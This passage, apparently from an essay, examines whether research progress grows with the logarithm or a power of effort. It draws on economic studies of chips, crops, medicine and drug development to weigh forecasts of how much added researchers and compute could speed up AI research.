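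The two formulas also imply different stopping points. For a fixed value and price, Davidson's formula gives a best yearly budget, which a funder should maintain, while the logarithm of accumulated effort gives a best total. Suppose a unit of knowledge has a lasting value of $10 billion and a unit of effort costs $50 million. When accumulated effort, R, is 100, another unit of effort adds 0.01 units of knowledge, worth $100 million. When R is 200, another unit adds only $50 million, which is what it costs, so a funder starting at 100 should buy 100 more units and then stop research altogether. If the value of knowledge instead grows by 4% a year relative to the price of effort, R should also grow by 4% a year. From an R of 200, that means buying about 8 units in the first year and 4% more each year after that.

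Under Rescher's law, as under Davidson's formula, budgets can keep growing for as long as the value of discoveries does. But if that value stops growing, Rescher's law has the harsher implication that even the existing budget eventually stops being worth spending.

When someone does research now that others would have done later, the main benefit is that the discoveries come sooner. Cotton-Barratt uses the logarithm mostly to estimate this benefit. Cotton-Barratt supposes, for example, that resources for medical research grow by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3% added to total resources then brings about 0.6 months of healthy life, and a doubling about 14 months. Future funding determines how long the extra research keeps the field ahead of where it would have been.

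### Other curves that fit the same records

Many accounts of diminishing returns establish only that inputs grew faster than outputs, which is true of any curve that bends downwards. Suppose a field's accumulated effort rises from 100 to 1,600 while its discoveries rise from 10 to 40. A logarithm fits these figures, with every ten more discoveries requiring about 2.5 times the accumulated effort, but so does a square root. Accumulated effort at 20 discoveries would have been about 250 under the logarithm and 400 under the square root, so a good record of the years in between could show which is right. The choice matters for forecasts because at an accumulated effort of 16,000, the logarithm predicts about 65 discoveries and the square root about 126.

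Improvements in weather forecasting have followed a power law. Gros reports that the German weather service halved its one-day forecast error about every ten years and its seven-day error about every forty, while computing power doubled every year and a half. Accuracy, the inverse of error, therefore scaled with computing power with an exponent of 0.15 for one-day forecasts and 0.0375 for seven-day forecasts. At those rates, halving the error takes about a hundred times the computing power for a one-day forecast and about a hundred million times for a seven-day one. Better models and more data also contributed, so computing power alone would have achieved less.

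The theoretical case for logarithmic returns also depends on how opportunities are distributed by cost-effectiveness. A forum post, *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, derives logarithmic returns only when the density of opportunities falls with the inverse square of cost-effectiveness, as in Cotton-Barratt's example of 100 problems. Other Pareto distributions give power laws. According to the post, the funder Open Philanthropy tends to assume logarithmic returns to its grants by default, but in 2021 it modelled the marginal return to funding GiveWell, a charity evaluator, as falling in inverse proportion to spending to the power 0.375. Doubling the spending lowers that marginal return by 23%, whereas under logarithmic returns it would halve.

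## What other sciences show when research spending grows

Davidson's remark about other sciences contains two claims, that funders have kept expanding research and that the additional research was never pointless. The first is easy to document, but the second is much harder because a field can advance steadily while spending more even if the extra spending didn't cause the advance.

The best-known data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with the rate of progress in the American economy as a whole and in several narrow fields, including computer chips, crops and the treatment of disease. They defined research productivity as the rate of progress divided by research effort. If twice as many researchers produce the same percentage improvement each year, productivity has halved.

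### How Bloom and colleagues measured effort

Research budgets rise partly because salaries do, so Bloom and colleagues divided spending by the average income of men with a university degree. If these graduates earn $100,000, a budget of $10 billion counts as 100,000 "effective researchers", even if much of the money buys equipment. The method also allows for differences in talent. If an expanding field has to hire less able people and pays them half as much, each counts as half a researcher.

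Dividing research spending by the graduate wage is an imperfect way to measure research effort. As more people go to university, the average graduate may become less able. The graduate wage would then rise more slowly than the cost of hiring a researcher of constant quality, and dividing by it would exaggerate the growth of effort. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used income per person instead of the graduate wage.

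The measure of progress differed by field. For the economy, it was growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital don't explain. For chips, it was growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and for crops, it was growth in yield per acre.

For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counted the years of life saved each year by falling death rates from a disease. Spending by disease was hard to find, so the paper measured effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials about the disease. The medical figures are the least reliable, because publications are usually treated as an output of research and their number can rise because scientists publish more readily.

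### Rising effort and mostly steady progress

The table gives their main results. We get the change in the rate of progress by dividing the rise in effort by the fall in research productivity. A value of 1 means the field progressed as fast at the end of the period as at the start.

| Field and period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Rate of progress at the end, relative to the start |
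|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 0.56 |
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 1 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 0.44 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 1.3 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.8 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 0.52 |
| Cancer deaths, 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 4.8-fold | 2.9 |
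| Breast cancer deaths, 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | 0.72 |
| Heart disease deaths, 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 0.96 |

The crop figures count only research on better seeds, and the medical figures count clinical trials. For some fields, measuring effort differently changes the results a great deal. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, effort on cotton rose only 1.7-fold and research productivity rose instead of falling. If publications are counted instead of trials, effort on all cancers together rose 3.5-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2.

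Chips are the clearest case because the output is easy to count and grew at a steady 35% a year. Yet Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The factor ranges from 8 to 26, depending on which companies and which parts of their research are counted. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but that mostly reflects the growth of one firm, which had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

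Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this a sign that ideas are "harder" to find. After 25 doublings, the next doubling adds roughly 32 million times as many transistors to a chip as the first one did, so it would be strange to expect the same number of people to manage it. This objection to the word is fair, and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But Davidson's formula describes the percentage growth rate, so that rate is the right measure for testing the formula.

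Returns to research don't always fall steadily. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. By 2006 each trial was associated with just over one year of life saved per 100,000 people, down from more than eight in 1985. The decline is hard to attribute to research alone, since death rates also depend on smoking, screening and how many patients get existing treatments. The benefits of a trial may also arrive years after its publication.

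Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell across the whole economy, as it did in narrow fields. The economy-wide figures matter because they include every new field that researchers opened. Figures for narrow fields alone could be misleading, since research as a whole could stay as productive as ever if money moved to a new technology whenever an old one was exhausted. Economy-wide productivity fell by about 5% a year, and at that pace research effort has to double every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

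They also examined individual companies, using sales growth as a rough measure of new ideas. In a group of 469 companies followed for three decades, effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell 9.2-fold, so sales growth fell by more than half. This evidence is weaker because young companies often grow fast and then slow down for reasons unrelated to research, and a company can gain sales by taking customers from a rival. Some companies may also have turned to "defensive" research, meant to protect their market position instead of improving their products. That would lower research productivity even if ideas had not become harder to find.

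### Why these records fit several curves

The figures appear to contradict the logarithmic formula. If American research effort equaled the scale constant c in the 1930s, the formula predicts that a 23-fold increase in effort would multiply the growth rate of productivity by 4.6. The version in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, with an elasticity of 3/4 in the 1930s, predicts that the growth rate would more than triple. The growth rate actually fell by almost half.

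A power law without fishing out fits the record even worse, because with λ = 0.75 it predicts growth 10.5 times as fast. So the record shows that either progress got harder as technology advanced or extra effort had almost no effect. It isn't evidence that a power law describes the effect of current effort better than a logarithm does.

We can see this by adding fishing out to each curve and choosing its exponent β so that the curve fits the whole period. Productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s. The table shows each curve's fitted β and what the curve predicts if effort suddenly rises from its recent level.

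| Effect of current effort | β needed to fit the record | Growth rate if effort doubles | Growth rate if effort rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, λ = 1 | 3.4 | 2 | 100 |
| Power law, λ = 0.75 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 32 |
| Power law, λ = 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Logarithm, effort at c in the 1930s | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Logarithm, effort at 8c in the 1930s | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

All five curves reproduce the same rise in productivity and fall in its growth rate, but their predictions for a hundredfold expansion differ by a factor of more than 50. The last three are close to one another even at a hundredfold, so a power law with a low enough λ gives predictions about as low as the logarithm's over that range.

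Bloom and colleagues report the first row, with β = 3.4, because they assume λ = 1. They chose this value because their measure of effort already allows for less talented recruits and economists don't agree on another value. They also argue that a lower λ would change only the size of the decline in research productivity. With λ = 0.75, productivity in the economy's research still falls by 4.1% a year, compared with 5.3% when λ = 1. This is a good defence of their conclusion that a constant number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth, but it doesn't help a forecaster who needs to know λ.

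*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses economy-wide data to estimate the return to research, λ/β, at about 0.32, which corresponds to a β of 3.1 if λ is 1. According to the paper, this estimate is reliable only for a reader who already believes that λ is well above zero, and the raw data don't particularly support the idea that growth in the number of researchers was an important cause of American productivity growth.

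This is a problem for Davidson's objection. If λ were zero, all the extra research since the 1930s would have been useless, yet the record of effort and productivity would look much the same. Few economists would believe the research was useless, and other evidence gives good reason to reject the idea, such as the many products that companies can trace to their own laboratories. But the aggregate record alone can't rule that out.

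The four crops allow a crude further test. Yields of all four roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so if β is the same for each, fishing out should have slowed them by similar amounts. The crops whose research effort grew most should therefore have sustained their yield growth best, but they didn't. Research effort on corn grew about twice as much as effort on cotton, or three times as much if crop protection is included, yet the growth rate of corn yields fell by more than half while that of cotton yields nearly tripled.

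Four crops are far too few to estimate λ, and farmers' other inputs and the weather also affect yields. A more serious problem is that funders may have put more money into corn because improvements there were becoming harder to find or more valuable. If funders spend more where improvements are harder to find, high spending will coincide with slow progress even where more effort helps a lot.

### What a sudden change in effort could reveal

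Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a change in effort that was unrelated to the field's progress and came too quickly for fishing out to matter. For example, a war might force scientists to move to another country, or a legislature might double a budget for political reasons. The change in the rate of progress over the next few years would then mostly reflect λ.

Such a study could examine the period between 1998 and 2003, when the budget of the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, doubled. It could at most distinguish a high elasticity from a low one, because a doubling is too small to test the logarithmic formula. In the table above, a doubling would raise the rate of progress by 15% under a power law with λ = 0.2 and by about 20% under a logarithm that started at c, and no measure of medical progress is precise enough to tell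 these apart.

Research budgets can also grow faster than research effort. Suppose a budget doubles but there are too few trained scientists, so salaries and other costs in the field rise by 20%. Effort then rises by only 67%. If the true λ is 0.75, the rate of progress rises by 47%. An economist who compared that increase with the doubled budget would estimate λ at 0.55. Dividing the budget by the average wage of all graduates wouldn't correct the mistake, because the shortage affects only one specialty.

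A fall in researchers' average ability has a similar effect. Suppose a field doubles its staff, but the new people are half as productive as the old. The effective workforce grows by only 50% and the rate of progress by 36%, so an economist who counted heads would estimate λ at 0.44. Some of what looks like crowding in the history of science may therefore be a shortage of talent. Copies of an AI system are equally able, so forecasters of automated research should use a λ that excludes the dilution of talent. This λ will be higher than historical estimates based on headcounts.

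Timing has the opposite effect. Bloom and colleagues expect λ to be lower for a sudden expansion than for a gradual one, because duplication and talent shortages are worst when a field tries to double its research within a year. A study of a sudden change measures this short-run λ, which would underestimate what the same money could achieve over decades but is the relevant value for a sudden jump in AI research.

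### Drug development, where spending grew and output barely did

Pharmaceutical research is the most obvious candidate for a field where further spending has become useless. Bloom and colleagues compared the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year with the research spending of American drug companies. Research effort rose ninefold after 1970, while the number of approvals showed very little trend for most of the period. In 2007, each new drug took eleven times as much research effort as in 1970.

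The extra spending may have achieved something even though the number of approvals stayed flat. Its effect depends on how many drugs companies would have found if they had kept spending at the 1970 level. If the easy drugs were running out, approvals would have fallen without the extra spending. If companies were duplicating one another's work, approvals might have been about the same without it. The record of spending and approvals fits both accounts.

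Drug research became more productive after 2007, which counts against the idea that it was simply running out of discoveries. By 2014 each new drug took less than half as much effort as in 2007, though still five times as much as in 1970, and 2014 and 2015 were among the years with the most approvals. Under the Jones law, research productivity can't recover while effort and the technology level are both rising. Something else must have caused the recovery, such as better research methods, easier approval or a shift towards drugs more likely to be approved. Someone who stopped drug research in 2007 because the trend made it look pointless would have done so just before productivity improved.

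The number of new drugs is a poor measure of their value. Bloom and colleagues note that only two or three of each year's new drugs become commercial successes. The count overstates the fall in research productivity if today's drugs are on average more useful than those of 1970, and understates it if companies increasingly develop close substitutes for existing drugs.

### Whether the extra research was worth its cost

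The rise in spending may count against the logarithm. Without fishing out, the logarithm implies that research effort per person stays roughly constant once effort is well above c. American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while the population grew about 2.4-fold, from roughly 127 million to 300 million, so effort per person rose about tenfold. Effort is measured as spending divided by wages, so the share of national income that goes to research must have risen by a similar factor.

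Fishing out weakens this apparently strong support for Davidson. The best research budget equals the elasticity times the total value of progress. Productivity growth did not speed up, so the value of each year's progress grew only about as fast as national income. With a constant elasticity, the best share of income for research would have stayed the same. So if funders were always choosing the best budget, a power law can't explain the tenfold rise either.

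The logarithm does somewhat worse. If effort was at c in the 1930s, the logarithm's elasticity fell from 0.72 to 0.30 as effort rose 23-fold, so the best share of income to spend on research should have fallen by more than half. But most of the puzzle is common to both curves. The most likely explanation, which is compatible with either curve, is a long period of catching up, since governments in the 1930s had hardly begun to pay for research.

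It would be more informative to know what an extra dollar of research brings society today, which we can roughly calculate from the same figures. Suppose productivity grows by 1.5% a year, research costs 3.5% of national income (roughly the recent American share for research and development), and society discounts future benefits by 5% a year. An extra 1% of research for one year then costs 0.035% of a year's income and, with λ = 1, raises productivity by 0.015%.

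With β = 3.4 and growth of 1.5%, fishing out makes this gain fade by about 5% a year. After discounting, the gain is worth about 0.15% of a year's income, or roughly $4 per dollar spent. The same calculation gives about $3.50 per dollar for λ = 0.75 and $1.30 for λ = 0.2. Under the logarithm, it gives about $1.60 if effort was at c in the 1930s and $1.20 if it was at 8c.

All the curves that fit the American record, including the logarithmic ones, imply that more research is still worth its cost to society. At least at today's scale, this goes against Davidson's claim that the formula would make further expansion pointless. But the calculation attributes all productivity growth to research. If half of that growth came from elsewhere, such as better management or research in other countries, the benefits would roughly halve, and the last three of the five curves would imply that an extra dollar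 of research loses money.

Semiconductor companies multiplied their research effort by 18 even though research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to demand, because better chips are useful in so many products that it was worth paying ever more for each doubling. They also found that fishing out is mild in this field, with a β of only 0.2 if λ is 1, because research productivity fell only 18-fold while chips improved about three million times. Further progress became expensive mainly because chips had already improved so much.

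### From other sciences to AI

Companies and governments kept funding research in all these fields because they expected to benefit from it, which doesn't require returns to follow a power law. Even where they were right, they only had to judge whether the next budget increase was worthwhile, and the slope of the returns curve near their current spending is enough to judge that.

The increases were also small compared with those in the AI forecasts. Effort on corn seeds grew by 7.8% a year for forty years, faster than research effort in the economy as a whole or in the chip industry. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes almost ninety years. None of the fields in the table expanded that much. Davidson is right that no science is known to have reached the far end of the curve, but there is no sign that any of these fields grew enough to show what happens there.

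The expansions were also gradual, so these fields had decades to train students, build laboratories and open new specialties. None of the fields in the table had to absorb the same increase within a year or two.

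## What is known about returns to effort in AI research

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort at AI companies has been tripling every year. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes just over six years, compared with almost ninety for research on corn seeds. AI research could therefore soon provide evidence about returns after very large increases in effort, but so far there are only thought experiments and a few rough measurements.

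### Three imaginary laboratories

The commenter in the 2025 exchange tested the CES function on extreme cases. In one, a company has today's compute but a single researcher, Bob, who is as able as a median employee but thinks a tenth as fast. Someone in Bob's world who believed ρ was −0.4 could conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about fourfold. This is absurd, because real companies already progress far more than four times as fast as Bob would. In another case, companies have today's staff but only a man with an abacus for a computer. By the same reasoning, modern chips would speed them up only fourfold.

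Davidson replied that a ceiling close to the present pace follows only if neither input is already a hard bottleneck. Bob can't use the compute he has, so his company would pay almost nothing for more, and in the abacus world another researcher would be worth almost nothing. But real companies want both more compute and more researchers.

A calculation supports this reply. Suppose Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of today's labour. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights at today's inputs, his company progresses about 1,900 times more slowly than today's, and unlimited labour would speed it up more than 10,000-fold. The CES function therefore gives the right result for Bob, but only if its weights are set at today's inputs rather than at his.

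The slow-aliens thought experiment is harder to dismiss, because by symmetry better researchers should speed up progress about as much as worse ones would slow it down. Davidson conceded that it may be an odd coincidence if labour helps a lot up to today's level and little beyond it, but thought that researchers' demand for compute could confirm that this is the case. The coincidence is also less odd than it looks, because a company that can buy both labour and compute will keep buying whichever is scarcer until neither is far more useful than the other.

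The symmetry also fails if machines take a fixed amount of time to run experiments. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. Researchers who think ten times more slowly take 5.5 times as long, while researchers who think ten times faster finish only 1.8 times as fast. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, the slower researchers take 9.1 times as long and the faster ones finish 5.3 times as fast. The symmetry argument is therefore strong only if experiments take up little of the time.

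The repaired logarithmic formula has a different problem with the aliens, because it limits how much a labour cut can slow progress. Cutting labour tenfold with experiments fixed cuts effort by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. Because the curve starts at zero and bends downwards, the rate of progress falls by no more than that factor, whatever the scale constant c. It falls by a factor of 2.5 if today's effort is c, and 1.7 if it is 10c.

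A tenfold slowdown requires at least a hundredfold cut in effective labour, so unless the aliens are also far less able, thinking speed must matter more than the number of researchers. The formula leaves this out because it treats someone who thinks ten times more slowly as a tenth of a researcher.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

The commenter also pointed out that if compute and labour were poor substitutes, companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, a prediction the commenter thought plainly false. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether the two are poor substitutes, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

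They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If σ is below 1, companies spend less on compute relative to wages as compute gets cheaper, and a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on research output. If σ is above 1, they spend relatively more, and there is no such ceiling.

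The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu ran the analysis once with compute as the input and once with near-frontier experiments, which require more compute as the largest models grow.

| Version of the analysis | σ, with compute as the input | σ, with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
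| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction for feedback between pay and hiring | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The two columns have opposite implications. With equal weights and a σ of 2.58, a thousand times the labour with the same compute would speed up progress about 330-fold. The model does not allow a negative σ, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra labour without more compute would not speed up progress.

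The result in the first column depends on how compute prices are calculated. With recalculated prices, the estimate falls from above 1 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this result as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling, though a distant one at about 325 times today's pace.

The second column depends on a guess about research compute, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time. The error margin is also wide. Once it includes uncertainty about the data, a ρ of −0.4 falls just within two standard errors of the estimate.

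Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The compute version uses better data, but if it were right, controlling for the size of training runs should not change the result, and doing so changes it completely. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably call the findings inconclusive.

Even a precise estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, would not settle whether progress grows with the logarithm of research effort or as a power law. A company's choice between researchers and compute depends on how the two combine into research effort, not on how much progress that effort brings. Two companies with the same budget would buy the same mix even if one had logarithmic returns to effort and the other had power-law returns.

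### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is rare public evidence of what AI research effort achieves. It is an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight AI chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 successive records. In July 2026, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate of how much human labour the improvement took.

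In interviews, two prolific contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement. A language model also estimated the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it, and its estimates were scaled up by 58% to match what the contributors said. The result was about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

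This price stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones law, this implies a β near zero over one doubling of speed, so there was hardly any fishing out. The METR researchers doubt that this would hold over a wider range. In the contest's early months, a 1% improvement cost only about $200, but contributors were mostly importing techniques that others had already paid to develop.

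The estimate probably leaves out a lot of work. One contributor reported about 500 further hours of thinking and discussion, while the estimate for the whole contest is 1,650 hours. The estimate also omits people who tried and never set a record. Their wasted effort is a large part of what a λ below 1 represents, so the steady number of hours per unit of progress can't show that people duplicated little work. The study compares only total hours with total progress, so it doesn't test whether progress doubled in months when people worked twice as much.

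The contest also differs from work on the largest models because a test run takes only minutes. Each of the two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute, and one said ideas were the bottleneck.

The METR researchers then gave six AI models the code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each, most of which went on experiments. After repeated checks, two older models had produced no speedup. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had sped up training by about 1.5% and 1%. At the human rate of $2,500 per 1%, $10,000 would have bought a 4% speedup.

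For the newer models, the gains rose roughly with the logarithm of accumulated spending. The METR researchers attribute this to a form of fishing out, in which agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon use them up. A more capable model might find other kinds, so the curve for one model doesn't show how returns change between generations. Gains this small are also hard to separate from random variation in training times.

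### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues use estimates for the whole AI industry to ask whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more staff or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return to research (λ/β) of 1. Each doubling of efficiency then requires a doubling of effort to keep the growth rate steady. In past data, a doubling of efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points on the index. For progress to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must at least double research effort, so each point must raise effort by at least roughly 15%.

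They estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

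Both numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues consider the reported fourfold gain an overestimate, and it applies only to labour. If labour and experiments count equally, four times the labour only doubles effort, and their 9% figure falls to about 4%. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. That is below 9% but still above the corrected 4%, so it seems reasonable to conclude that progress did not sustain itself over this period. However, the 9% is an average, and they believe that the effect of each point is growing.

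Cunningham and colleagues argue that nobody knows how human researchers, AI systems and experiments combine, because this depends on poorly understood returns to intelligence. Their calculation of whether progress is now accelerating by itself needs only the elasticities at today's level of effort, so it doesn't require choosing a scale constant or a curve, such as a logarithm or a power law. Someone might be able to measure those elasticities without knowing the whole curve.

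However, the result does not show how long an acceleration would last. Suppose the three elasticities in the condition multiply to 1.5, above the threshold of 1, and that λ is 0.4 today. If returns to effort follow a power law, the product stays at 1.5. If they follow a logarithm with the same elasticity today, the product falls to about 0.55 once effort has grown a hundredfold, and the acceleration ends before then.

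### Curves in recent forecasting models

Forecasters who need to look further ahead have to choose a curve for the returns to effort, and recent models mostly use a constant elasticity. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies rules for slowing AI development, using a model in which the speed of research rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. Gan presents the exponent of 1/2 as an illustration, not an estimate. The choice of curve matters little in the main scenario because research compute grows only eightfold. Research becomes 2.8 times as fast under the square root and 2.2 times as fast under a logarithm with the same initial elasticity.

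The shape of the curve matters far more in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which uses the Jones law with a λ between 0 and 1. In its model, AI systems can do only some research tasks, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks left to humans limit total research output. With the paper's main parameter values, unlimited AI labour could raise output about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do nine-tenths.

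A software intelligence explosion in this model requires two returns to exceed 1, one for the range of tasks that AI can do and one for how efficiently it does them. Tadepalli estimates the second at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. The data aren't enough to estimate λ separately, but both returns are proportional to it. If the effort term were logarithmic and today's effort equaled c, λ would fall enough to bring the 1.07 estimate below 1 after effort had grown by about a third.

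In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) apply a power law to experimental compute alone. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that AI systems complete half the time. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Based on OpenAI's spending projections, they expect AI to manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

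Their data also allow a rough test of the logarithm. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research and training compute grew at nearly the same rate, so both rose about a thousandfold. If research compute had started at c, the logarithm's elasticity would have fallen from 0.72 to 0.14, and algorithmic progress should have slowed to about a fifth of its earlier rate. If algorithms and training compute had contributed equally at first, time horizons should have been growing about 40% more slowly by the end. But Tadepalli reports that they have doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days since 2019.

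This is evidence against progress growing with the logarithm of raw research compute, unless the slowdown is yet to come. Progress could still grow with the logarithm of the number of near-frontier experiments, since that number may not have increased at all. Other changes, such as help from AI systems, could also have hidden a slowdown.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, object to the power law in the Jones law for a different reason. Taken literally, it implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes. They describe Phil Trammell's alternative, which combines research effort and the current level of software in a CES function with a negative ρ. This limits how much extra effort can achieve, and the limit depends on how good the software already is. They add that this change makes the model harder to estimate.

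### What companies spend

Company budgets show what managers expect from more research effort. According to Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's compute spending has grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022, and its staff about 2.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

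If a company chooses its inputs to minimise costs, the share of research money it spends on an input equals the elasticity of effort with respect to that input. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds. The exponent on labour would then be about 1/3 instead of Davidson's 1/2, so a thousand times the labour would multiply effort by 10 instead of 32. If today's effort equals c, a tenfold speed-up in the logarithmic model would need about a billion times the labour instead of a million.

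The lower exponent also makes a software intelligence explosion less likely, because λ/β must then exceed 3 instead of 2 if the number of experiments is fixed. Tadepalli lists published central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the upper ends of some ranges reach 3. But spending shares reflect what managers believe, and one participant in the 2025 exchange suspected that AI companies spend too little on labour for historical and cultural reasons. The shares could also change greatly if AI labour became abundant.

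The growth of these budgets is consistent with logarithmic returns. When effort is well above c, logarithmic returns justify increasing it as fast as the value of progress grows relative to the price of effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, the same rate they assume for research effort. If revenue is a fair guide to the value of progress, a company facing logarithmic returns could reasonably have expanded this fast. However, investors provide much of the money, so the budgets also reflect hopes about future revenue.

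### Experiments that could tell the curves apart

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data, and that the best next step is to run experiments. They propose, for example, randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well, possibly using AI systems instead of people to save money.

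The range of budgets is crucial. The table shows what three curves predict if a company multiplies both staff and experiments. The logarithm assumes the smallest team's effort is c, and the other two curves' parameters are set to match the logarithm at ten times the effort.

| Research effort | Power law | Logarithm | Ceiling (Amdahl's law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
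| 100 | 12 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 10 | 4.7 |

An experiment with two budgets, one ten times the other, couldn't show whether returns follow a power law or a logarithm. Adding a third budget, a hundred times the smallest, would make this possible with enough teams. If the results of equally funded teams typically differ by a factor of two, the experiment would need about 34 teams at each budget.

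Varying compute alone could also mislead, because progress may level off when the team has no time to use the extra compute. If progress keeps rising when the team grows along with compute, then compute and labour are poor substitutes for each other. If progress still levels off, the likely cause is work that researchers must do in sequence.

Large teams may also slow down because of fishing out rather than stepping on toes. To distinguish the two, a company could give some teams ten units of effort for one week and others one unit a week for ten weeks. If only accumulated effort matters, both groups should make the same progress. If stepping on toes follows the logarithm and the slower group's weekly effort equals c, that group should make almost three times as much progress as the other.

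Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. If they work well, companies can replace near-frontier experiments with small ones, and any ceiling set by compute is much higher. The test would help decide between the two columns of Whitfill and Wu's results, but not between a logarithm and a power law. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for the initial training of models improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale, so small experiments may miss part of the progress. A full test needs as much compute as the largest training runs, and few organisations have that much.

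Their remaining proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on both old and new data, then compare the four results. This can't identify the curve either, but it would correct the other measurements. If companies have been buying much more data each year, progress may have stayed steady while the returns to researchers and experiments fell.

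A survey would be cheaper than any of these. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would give rough elasticities at today's level of effort, but a doubling is too small to show which curve returns follow. If λ is 0.4 today, doubling effort speeds up progress by 32% under a power law and 29% under a logarithm. A hundredfold increase speeds it up 6.3-fold and 3-fold, respectively. Managers might notice that difference, if they could judge such a large expansion.
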